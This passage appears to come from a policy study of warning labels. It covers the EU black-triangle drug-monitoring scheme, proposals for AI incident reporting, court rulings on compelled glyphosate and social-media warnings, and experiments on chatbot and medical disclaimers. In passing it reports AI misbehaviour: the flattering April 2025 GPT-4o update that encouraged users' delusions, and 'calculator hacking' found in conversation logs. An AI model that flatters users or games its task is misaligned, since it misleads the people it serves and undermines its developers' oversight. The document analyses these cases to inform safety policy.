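Doctors and patients report only a small share of side effects. Januskiene and colleagues cite a review that put the unreported share as high as 94%. If the triangle raised reporting even modestly, regulators could spot problems sooner.

In EMA's survey, 88% of respondents said they would definitely or probably report a side effect of a triangle medicine. The same percentage said so for any new medicine, so the symbol itself may add nothing to their intentions. Of the 227 people who had reported a side effect of a triangle medicine, 37% said the triangle had influenced them. Half of the Finnish professionals who knew about the scheme said they reported more readily for these medicines, while 54% of the British cancer clinicians said the triangle made no difference to their reporting. Such answers are weak evidence of behaviour, as were those of the people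 who rated a sign highly after mixing chemicals without looking at it.

EMA therefore looked at the reports themselves. It took the 11 medicines on the December 2015 list that had received at least 10 reports a month from Europe. For each, it compared the trend in reports during the 12 months before listing with the trend during the 12 months after. The trend had gone up if, for example, monthly reports had been rising by two each month and then began to rise by five.

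| Reason for listing | Medicines | Trend rose | No significant change | Trend fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New active substance | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Required safety study | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

EMA thought the study might have been underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably. A medicine that averages 10 reports a month will often get 7 in one month and 13 in another by chance. By a rough calculation, if its reports had been level before listing, they would have had to more than double over the following year for the analysts to have an 80% chance of finding a significant change in trend. This method would probably have missed a one-fifth increase in reporting caused by the triangle, though such an increase would have been a success for regulators.

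Reporting probably did change, since five significant changes among 11 medicines are more than chance would normally produce, but it rose for some medicines and fell for others. Reports also depend on sales, news coverage and how long a drug has been available. The study could not separate these from the effect of the triangle, and a larger sample would not have solved that problem. The falls may have occurred because regulators often required a safety study after an EU-wide review of a substance, and the review itself could have prompted a burst of reports that later died down.

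The design was also limited because it needed a year of reports from before each medicine was listed. New medicines, which the triangle is mainly meant for, now normally carry it from their first day on sale, so they have no earlier reports for comparison. The five new substances in the study must already have been on the market when they joined the list.

EMA also examined what happened to safety signals, which are information about possible side effects that needs investigation. Its safety committee assessed 269 signals between April 2013 and December 2016, of which 58 concerned only substances in triangle medicines. Regulators changed the product information after 38% of the assessments for triangle medicines and 49% of those for other medicines. EMA could not conclude that the triangle affected the outcome. Still, the figures show that one important part of the system behind the symbol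 works, because signals often lead to new text in the leaflet.

The European Commission concluded in 2019 that the evidence did not show whether the triangle affected the reporting or detection of side effects. It asked national regulators to keep promoting reporting and collecting data, particularly on required safety studies and on brands with the same substance, and saw no need to change the law immediately. EMA and the national agencies doubted that even a longer study with more medicines could prove that the triangle caused more reports. The question was also harder to answer because 60% of member states did not separately identify reports about triangle medicines.

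The EU has since reformed its medicines legislation for other reasons, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a paediatric research network, the new Regulation and Directive enter into force on 23 December, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028. The reform may end the use of the triangle. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text from February, specifies the safety information that EMA must publish on its web portal but does not include a list of medicines under additional monitoring. However, the symbol also has a legal basis in the rules on product information, which belong to the companion Directive, so this omission is not conclusive. The existing scheme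 should in any case continue until the new provisions apply.

### Collecting reports of harm from AI

The black triangle directs people to a reporting system that regulators already run. Gailmard and colleagues propose that the US government build such a system for AI. Officials would have to decide which events are reportable, what a report must contain, who has to file one and how soon, who may read it, and what penalties or protections apply.

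Their main recommendation is to start with a narrow duty on AI developers to report severe events, such as safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches. Users, and businesses that build on a developer's model, could report lesser harms voluntarily. In other industries, broad duties have overwhelmed agencies with low-priority reports. A purely voluntary system risks producing too few reports, because companies hold most of the technical information and may prefer not to share it. Requiring a report after a particular event also gives a company less choice over what to disclose than requiring it to assess its own risks periodically.

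Gailmard and colleagues borrow several details from existing American systems. Makers of automated driving systems must submit accident data within a day. NASA's aviation reporting system protects people who file reports from civil liability and some penalties, including suspension of a pilot's certificate, and removes names from reports before releasing them. The proposal would also use existing agencies, so reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA along with reports of other device failures.

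The most useful reports for someone writing a label describe something nobody expected. A narrow duty to report can miss these, because a government can't list in advance failures that no one has foreseen. It can reduce the problem by requiring reports of all severe events, such as a death or a permanent injury, whatever the cause. But the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably not have met that threshold in its first days, so any reports that revealed it would have been voluntary.

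They might not have revealed it. A patient usually knows that a rash is unwelcome, but a person may be grateful to a chatbot that has encouraged their delusion. Relatives, doctors and teachers may notice such harms first, so a reporting system for AI would need to accept reports from people who have never used the product.

Reports are also much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. If 50 people report the same failure, the true number of cases could be 50 or 5,000. AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because many of them keep records of conversations. Once reports have identified a failure, a developer can search a sample of those records to estimate its rate, as OpenAI's researchers did for calculator hacking, and then look for what triggers it. The developer could then provide a measured rate and specific advice for a previously unknown danger,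 and the label could change accordingly.

### What a triangle for AI models would need

An AI version of the triangle could include the explanation that the European statement lacks. It might read: "This model is new, and we have less experience of it than of older ones. If it does something harmful or strange, please report it here." (Proposals to give AI a much fuller label, modelled on prescription drugs, come up later with medical AI.)

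The last word, "here", would have to link to a way to report. Finnish professionals wanted information about additional monitoring in the software they already used at work, and their top request for improving reporting was to make it easier. A chatbot could meet both wishes with a button in the conversation that attaches the relevant exchange to a report, if the user agrees. A thumbs-down click is a poor substitute because it may mean only that an answer was dull.

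Someone then has to read the reports. If one in every 10,000 of ChatGPT's billion users filed a report each month, there would be 100,000 a month, so software would have to do much of the sorting. A developer could run the system itself, but it would then be deciding whether its own product deserved a worse label. The AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project included in Gailmard and colleagues' survey of existing systems, already accepts voluntary reports about AI. However, it offers no formal protection to people who report and cannot compel developers to search their records. A public body that could compel those searches could do for AI models what EMA's safety committee does for medicines.

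The label also needs a rule for its removal, like the one for OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label. Without one, it would spread to more products, as the triangle did, and users would learn to ignore it. The triangle's five-year limit would not suit AI, because a company may replace a model within months, and restarting the five years with every update would keep the label on permanently.

A better rule might base the label's removal on how much the model has been used. Suppose that users report 6% of the failures they meet, in line with the worst estimate for medicines. If a model then has 100 million conversations without a report of a particular failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the true rate below about 1 in 2 million, a far lower limit than 10,000 tests before release could establish. The calculation works only for failures that people recognise, since a failure that nobody reports would go undetected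 however common it was. And a service with 10 million conversations a day would reach 100 million in ten days, too soon to reveal harms that build up over months, such as emotional reliance. The rule would therefore also need a minimum period, and the label would have to return after a major update to the model.

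## The glyphosate cancer warning and the limits on compelled labels

The black triangle does not name a danger, so drug companies do not have to print a claim they dispute. California tried to require a much more specific label. In 2015 a panel of experts classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as a probable cause of cancer. State law then required sellers to warn customers, although nearly every regulator that had studied the chemical thought it unlikely to cause cancer. Farm groups and Monsanto, the maker of the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, sued. California proposed five wordings, three of which mentioned the disagreement, and federal judges rejected all five.

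In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), Judge Callahan wrote the opinion for two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. An American state that wants to require a label on an AI product would face the same constitutional tests.

### How California came to list glyphosate

In 1986, California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires the state to keep a list of chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone in California to a listed chemical. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. An attorney general who thinks a citizen's case has no merit must say so in a letter, but the citizen can go ahead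 anyway.

A business need not warn if it can prove that the exposure is within a set limit. That limit is the level at which, by calculation, no more than one person in 100,000 would get cancer after a lifetime of exposure. For glyphosate, the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) set the limit at 1,100 micrograms a day. A business that relied on this exemption could still have to defend it in court.

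State law requires OEHHA, which runs the list, to add any chemical that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, identifies as a human or animal carcinogen. In March 2015, IARC gathered 17 experts for eight days to review the published studies of several herbicides. They found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans and sufficient evidence that it does in animals, and classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". When OEHHA listed glyphosate in July 2017, California was declaring that it "knew" the chemical caused cancer, even though OEHHA had twice assessed glyphosate in drinking water and thought it unlikely to be a cancer hazard.

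IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a chemical can cause cancer at some dose, perhaps one far higher than anybody encounters. It doesn't assess risk, the likelihood of cancer at real-world doses. Of the four parts of a full warning, IARC supplied the danger and the consequence but not the likelihood. Much AI testing has the same limitation. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a model on the thousandth attempt has shown that the model can give one, but not how often ordinary users get one.

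The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". It complained that IARC had considered only some of the available studies, included genetic studies of worms, fish and reptiles, and not allowed public comment. Regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea also thought glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. In August 2019 EPA announced that it would not approve glyphosate labels with California's warning, which the agency considered false. OEHHA called this "disrespectful of the scientific process", according to Daily Intake's *EPA Refuses to Approve Glyphosate Labels with Proposition 65 Cancer Warning* (2019).

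In June 2022 a different panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out part of EPA's latest glyphosate decision for lack of substantial evidence. EPA stood by its conclusion and promised to explain it better.

### The tests for a compelled statement

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right of people and companies to stay silent as well as to speak. A government can still compel some statements if its reasons are good enough, and some statements require stronger reasons than others.

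| Test | Statements it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable link to a substantial public interest, without an undue burden on the speaker |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Other commercial statements | The requirement directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
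| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial statements | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

The first test takes its name from a lawyer in Ohio, Philip Zauderer, who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose this. The Ninth Circuit has since applied the test to disclosures meant to protect public health, as well as those meant to correct misleading advertisements, over the objections of several of its judges. A government has a good chance of winning under *Zauderer* but very little chance under strict scrutiny, so most of the argument in these cases is about which test applies.

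### Five attempts at a wording

| Date | California's wording, in brief | The judges' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard text | Glyphosate is "known to the State of California to cause cancer" | Readers would not guess the legal meaning of "known" |
| 2018 | California law lists glyphosate "as causing cancer" | Essentially the same message |
| 2018 | The same, plus IARC's finding of a hazard and EPA's "tentative" view that there is none | The evidence appears balanced, or even in IARC's favour |
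| 2019–20 | California deems glyphosate "known to cause cancer" because of IARC's finding, but EPA thinks cancer unlikely | "Known" is still there, and the evidence still appears balanced |
| 2022 | IARC says probably carcinogenic, while EPA and "other authorities" say not likely; "potential risk" depends on exposure | The overall message is still that glyphosate is unsafe |

The trial judge blocked the standard text in February 2018, about four months before the duty to warn was to take effect. At an earlier hearing, he had suggested wordings with more context about the scientific debate. The attorney general rejected them because they would "dilute" the warning, but proposed something similar after the judge ruled against him.

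OEHHA consulted EPA, with which it had quarrelled in 2019, on the 2022 text. EPA (2022) wrote that it could approve the new language because California now acknowledged the federal position, though EPA's own view of the science had not changed. OEHHA's *Safe Harbor Warning Regulation for Exposures to Glyphosate from Consumer Products* (2022) put the wording into effect from January 2023, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the wording ten months later.

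### The majority and the dissent

Callahan accepted that every sentence in the later wordings might be true, but she held that true sentences could still mislead when put together. She thought the phrase "other authorities have made similar determinations" in the 2022 text concealed how many authorities disagreed with IARC. She also objected to the word "risk", because neither IARC nor any regulator had found that glyphosate posed one.

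Callahan also found every version controversial, because reputable scientists disagreed and the companies would have to deliver a message they rejected. In 2022, the court had found a warning about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, controversial even though opinion was much more evenly divided than on glyphosate, with EPA and IARC on the same side. Callahan wrote that "uncontroversial" does not mean unanimous, but she did not say how much disagreement is too much.

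Having ruled out *Zauderer*, she applied intermediate scrutiny. California had a substantial interest in its citizens' health, but in her view a warning about a risk that no regulator had confirmed did not directly advance that interest. The state could also publicise its view on its website or in an advertising campaign.

Better wording would probably not have saved the warning. Callahan declined to send the 2022 text back to the trial judge because no further fact-finding could fix it while the scientific debate continued. So in the Ninth Circuit, a state apparently can't make companies warn about a risk that experts dispute, even if the warning describes the dispute.

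Judge Mary Schroeder dissented. She considered all five sentences of the 2022 text accurate and wanted the trial judge to consider it first. She pointed out that every product warning conflicts with the maker's wish to sell more, so a company's dislike of the message can't make it controversial. The majority had taken that idea from a Supreme Court case about abortion notices in pregnancy clinics, which she thought had nothing to do with consumer protection. She preferred a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit reviewed Berkeley's notice about mobile phone radiation sentence by sentence and let it stand. She also recalled that makers of hazardous products had paid for studies to create doubt about the dangers.

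Callahan replied that nobody had manufactured this controversy, and that the companies' objection counted because most authorities shared it. That is a reasonable answer for glyphosate, one of the most studied chemicals in the world, but Schroeder's worry is more serious for AI. A tobacco company had to pay for research to cast doubt on other people's findings, whereas an AI company can leave a question open by not measuring the behaviour. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy in April 2025, so a state that wanted to require a warning about flattery that month would have had little evidence to cite.

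### Cigarettes, where the science was settled

In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco v. FDA*. The FDA had ordered cigarette makers to print eleven warnings with realistic pictures of smoking-related harm. The companies argued that the pictures were there to provoke emotion, not to inform. The court held that a picture can be factual even if it upsets people, and that the warnings passed the *Zauderer* test. (A trial judge in Texas later suspended them, but on a point about the FDA's powers under the tobacco statute.)

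The tobacco companies presumably disliked their message as much as Monsanto disliked California's, but the Fifth Circuit's definition of "uncontroversial" does not depend on how the speaker feels. A statement is uncontroversial if nobody disputes its truth in good faith on scientific grounds and it is not an integral part of a live political or moral debate. Two weeks earlier, the same court had applied this definition in ruling against Texas, which wanted health warnings on pornography websites.

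### What Proposition 65 does to readers and makers

Proposition 65 gives businesses a reason to warn too much, because a label costs very little and the state's approved wordings protect them from lawsuits. A company unsure whether its product is under the limit will often do best to add the label. Shoppers then can't tell a dangerous product from a harmless one labelled as a precaution. When Callahan wrote, the approved short form was a symbol, the word "WARNING", the word "Cancer" and a web address. It left out the name of the chemical, the likelihood of harm and how to avoid it.

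In the Berkeley phone case, Judge Michelle Friedland compared warnings about minor risks to "crying wolf", saying they make people trust other warnings less. Main and Darke's experiments suggested the opposite, but they did not test anything close to decades of exposure to near-identical cancer notices.

The law can also affect people who never read a label, because a company can avoid the warning by removing the chemical or reducing it to below the limit. In 2024, researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that levels of many listed chemicals in Americans' bodies had fallen after California listed them, both in the state and in the rest of the country. In interviews the researchers published in 2025, most of the business leaders said that Proposition 65 had led their companies to reformulate products.

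The body measurements can't show how much of the fall Proposition 65 caused, since federal rules and bad publicity often came at about the same time. The interviews support the explanation, but people who agree to discuss chemical safety with researchers may work for unusually careful firms. Reformulation also doesn't always make a product safer. After California listed the plastics chemical BPA, its levels fell, but levels of BPS, a close relative that the state had not yet listed, rose.

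A label for AI could have a similar exemption. Suppose a state required a warning about emotional reliance unless an audit found it in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 replies. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 32.1, so it would have needed the label. The company could have removed the label by cutting that rate by about 70%. Such a rule would give the company a reason to fix the model even if no user read the warning. But it would work only for failures that somebody can measure, and a company might reduce the measured failure while a related one got worse, as with BPA and BPS.

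### Warning labels on social media

Courts have begun to apply these tests to digital products. A 2024 Colorado law requires large social media platforms to give users under 18 information, supported by peer-reviewed research, about how social media affects the developing brain and health. A platform can comply by showing a pop-up when a user has spent an hour on it in a day, or is using it between 10 pm and 6 am, and repeating the pop-up at least every half hour. A teenager who used the platform for three hours in the afternoon would see the pop-up at least five times and would probably learn to ignore it.

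NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Snap and YouTube, challenged the law before it took effect. Judge Martínez blocked it in November 2025 in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. He did not treat the notices as commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and the platforms had no economic motive to display them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people about the risks, but found that the state could inform them itself or encourage platforms to do so voluntarily.

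If the lack of an economic motive were enough to make a notice noncommercial, almost no product warning would count as commercial speech, since hardly any company has an economic motive to warn people about its own product. Callahan treated the glyphosate label as commercial speech even though it would have put buyers off. A better distinction is that Colorado's notices about social media don't concern a particular product. A notice about one chatbot, shown to its users, would be closer to a label on a weedkiller than to Colorado's notices.

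Martínez and Callahan both relied on the state's ability to deliver its message itself, which it could do for almost any label. Colorado's attorney general argued that schools and government campaigns are no substitute for a message at the point of use, but Martínez noted that he offered no evidence. There is some evidence, including Smith's finding that labels on a product work as reminders. It probably would not have been enough, since Martínez added that a small gain in effectiveness could not satisfy strict scrutiny.

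Colorado appealed in December 2025, according to AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, a commentary supporting the ruling. Eighteen attorneys general defended the notices as "fact-based" in a brief described in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado Amid Challenge* (2026). In July the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups told the appeals court that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

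Other states have gone ahead with warning laws. Minnesota's law requires users to confirm that they understand a warning before continuing, according to NetChoice (2026), which sued in April. The judge did not block the law before it took effect, but the attorney general agreed not to enforce it immediately, MPR News (2026) reported. NetChoice has also sued over California's law, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*. It has sued over New York's law too, citing the Colorado ruling, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

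Judges don't agree on how much of what a platform does is speech. Martínez rejected the argument that a platform's relationship with its users is purely commercial, because choosing and arranging posts is expression. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a law on "addictive" feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A chatbot's replies are harder to classify than a feed or a weedkiller, because the company neither writes them one by one nor passes on other people's posts.

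Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, most of which take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to any of them.

### Which statements about AI would pass

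These are guesses about how a court would apply *Zauderer* if it treated the label as commercial speech.

| Required statement | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are talking to an AI" | Pass | Nobody disputes it |
| "This chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers" | Pass | Makers already tell users this |
| "This model is new, and its maker wants reports of problems" | Pass, if true | It makes no claim about any particular danger |
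| "In an audit, 39 of every 100,000 replies contained hateful content" | Uncertain | Accurate for one version, but misleading after an update |
| "Chatbots harm teenagers' mental health" | Fail | Researchers disagree, as they do about social media |
| "Some experts think AI could cause human extinction, and others disagree" | Probably fail | Accurate, but so was California's 2022 text |

Whether a warning is open to dispute can change quickly. OpenAI could have disputed a warning about flattery when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but little more than a week later it published the same conclusion itself. It had already withdrawn the update by then, so a label would have been no use.

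Such admissions may be the most useful material for a state that wants to require labels. The Berkeley notice survived partly because it summarised what federal rules already made phone manufacturers print in their manuals. A state could require a chatbot company to show users a summary of the dangers described in its own system card. The company would find it hard to call its own findings controversial, but the requirement might lead it to publish fewer of them.

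Callahan objected to "potential risk" because readers would take it to mean that a risk existed, and a judge could object to "this model may have unknown dangers" for the same reason. A description of the testing would be safer in court, such as "The maker tested this model in 10,000 conversations, none of them longer than an hour." But that is a disclosure, like "High in sugar" on a drink, and readers would have to work out for themselves why it matters.

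## "Can make mistakes": the standing disclaimer on chatbots

Some chatbot companies already tell users that their products can give wrong answers. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes the line that ChatGPT carries, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has a warning in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type their questions, according to Campbell (2026) in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

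ChatGPT's line is a disclaimer with a short instruction. OpenAI gives users more detail in a help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, and a guide for parents, *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*. The table compares the line and these two documents with the four parts of a full warning.

| Part of a full warning | Line on the screen | Help page and family guide |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Mistakes" | Wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and studies, overconfident answers |
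| Consequence | None | Little beyond being misled |
| Likelihood | "Can" | No rate, but higher for ambiguous questions, very specific details and recent events |
| How to avoid it | "Check" | Verify quotations and data, open the links, use the search tool, treat the answer as a first draft |

OpenAI knows some of the triggers for invented facts, so its disclaimer could be more specific. For example, "ChatGPT can invent sources. Open links before relying on them" is only ten words long and includes both a danger and an action. But it leaves out every other kind of mistake and would look odd under a request for a birthday poem, so a company that wants a single line for every conversation will tend to choose a vague one.

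Following the instruction to "Check important info" can also take a lot of work. A user can check a quotation in a few seconds by opening a link, but someone who has asked whether two medicines interact must find a reliable source and read it, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. A user who checks every important answer therefore loses much of the chatbot's usefulness. Checking only the answers that sound doubtful can miss errors because, as OpenAI warns on the help page, the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer.

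### An experiment with 400 people

A good disclaimer would make people less likely to follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance), without putting them off advice that is right. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested a disclaimer and two alternatives against this standard.

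The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States through an online research platform and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of items in two glass jars, which held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the advice was randomly right or wrong with equal probability. For the jars, the advice ranged from far too low to far too high. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

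The control group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. A second group saw the same advice with an extra sentence at the end, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted in red or pink the words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument without its conclusion, such as a jar calculation with the last step missing.

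Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since the others involved no decision about whom to trust. They divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice that they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people were just as likely to follow bad advice as good. These are the results for the logic questions (the researchers calculated the ratios before rounding):

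| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance. Highlighting and implicit answers also seemed to make people follow less of the good advice, though these drops were small enough to be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = .04, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the disclaimer had no effect).

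That result is fragile. Three interventions on two tasks make at least six comparisons. If none of the interventions worked, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The rise from 66% to 71% in following good advice was not significant on its own (*p* = .2), and the disclaimer group did not get significantly more answers right than the control group. Across all groups, participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They could have reached 62% if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model.

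In the jar task, no intervention significantly improved the ratio. People who saw the disclaimer moved their estimates less towards the advice. When only near-complete adoption counted as following the advice, the disclaimer cut the share of bad advice followed from 32% to 21%. The share of good advice followed also fell, from 47% to 39%, though that could be chance. Leaving out the last step of the calculation more clearly reduced how much good advice people followed, from 91% to 67% by the loosest measure, which counted any move towards the advice.

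Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose the highlighting results hold and a user disagrees with the chatbot 100 times. If half of the chatbot's advice is good, as in the experiment, highlighting makes the user follow 9 fewer bad pieces of advice and 7 fewer good ones. If 90 of the 100 pieces are good, the user follows about 2 fewer bad pieces and 13 fewer good ones. A warning that only makes people more sceptical therefore does more harm as models improve.

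ChatGPT's disclaimer probably has less effect than the one in the experiment, which came at the end of each answer and gave a fuller instruction. The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. Bo and colleagues note that this step may itself make people think harder. Someone who goes straight to a chatbot has no answer of their own to compare with the reply.

### Why one session is not enough

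The disclaimer group saw the extra sentence four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. Habituation develops over many more exposures than that. A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day receives 3,650 answers a year, all with the same line on the screen. To measure habituation, researchers would have to follow users for weeks or months, include some wrong answers, and see whether users became less likely to catch them.

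Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not last. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users, or for tools that people use only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. They suggest varying the disclaimer within the conversation, or showing it only where errors are common.

In a smaller experiment, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people read short paragraphs about finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small print, in bold, in a banner or not at all. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The bold version scored 3.40 and paragraphs with no disclaimer scored 3.12, a difference that was not significant. Because participants reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, these ratings are not useful evidence about whether disclaimers work. One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its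 limits, which increased their confidence in it. Disclaimers might backfire in this way, but a few comments can't show how often. Todkar suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, but did not measure habituation.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer can also appear within an answer, as when a chatbot asked about a rash begins by saying it is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each, in early 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

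| Year of the models' release | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Highest single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4, 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |

The starting figure comes from a single model, and most of the 2024 average comes from another. But disclaimers also became less common across OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 26.3% of answers, GPT-4 in 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo in 14.7% and GPT-4.5 in none.

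Even early models sometimes left out disclaimers where patients most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about the safety and interactions of medicines, where a wrong answer can be fatal.

Sharma and colleagues also gave models that can read images 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The more accurately a model read them, the less often it included a disclaimer (*r* = −0.64). The correlation was strongest for mammograms and was not significant for chest X-rays or skin photographs alone. Newer models tend to be more accurate, and they also had fewer disclaimers, so the correlation may only reflect separate changes over time. It doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because the models had improved.

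The researchers report that the share of image answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, which would put a simple average of the four 2025 models at around 10%.

The largest limitation is that Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, which developers use to build a model into their own products. A consumer app also gives the model the company's standing instructions and shows its own notices on screen, so a ChatGPT user may see "can make mistakes" beneath a medical answer that contains no disclaimer. The prominence of these notices also matters. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticises Google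 for playing down the warnings on the AI summaries above its search results.

### "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. Two later studies show that this choice makes a large difference. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. The models indicated in 97% of their 908 answers that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, one of the four, had included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers in this study contained an explicit or urgent recommendation to see a doctor.

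Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, put questions about 19 mental health cases to 41 models and collected 35,055 answers. Only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. An AI model did the counting, and people who coded a sample of the answers found that recommendation in 74%. The models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and in 66% of answers to clinicians.

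Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern in disclaimers across developers or generations. Among answers to people who asked about themselves, the disclaimer rate fell from 62% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 8% to 91%, then fell to 4%. Grok 4.6 was still at 40%. The rates also depend heavily on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of mental health answers in the earlier test, but for only 12% of patients in this one.

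Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. In Flathers and colleagues' data, each Claude model included an explicit disclaimer in at most 5% of its answers to patients but recommended a professional in at least 86%. Whether Claude usually acknowledged its limits depends on whether recommending a professional counts as doing so.

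### Should every medical answer carry a disclaimer?

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be compulsory in all medical answers. They argue that people may mistake fluent, authoritative text for advice that a clinician has approved, and that even a very accurate model is no substitute for a professional. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suggests in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that removing disclaimers may be a way for companies to win users' trust and increase use of their products. If so, companies are unlikely to restore them unless they are required to.

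However, Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers but did not test whether readers who saw one made better decisions. Most people already know that a chatbot is not a doctor, and the sentence "I am not a doctor" gives them nothing to do. They also have good reason to stop reading it if it appears above answers about both hiccups and chest pain.

Sharma and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, because they want the wording to vary with the seriousness of the question and the likelihood of misunderstanding. Models already vary their advice in a similar way. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested recommended a doctor more urgently when the patient's symptoms were more urgent. But "see a doctor" can become a standing disclaimer too. A doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice would be enough at first for 34% of the questions, yet the models mentioned professional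 help in nearly every answer. For those patients, the useful information is how soon to go and which symptoms should prompt them to go sooner. Requiring answers to include those details would fit the evidence on warnings better than requiring "I am not a doctor".

### Stating uncertainty answer by answer

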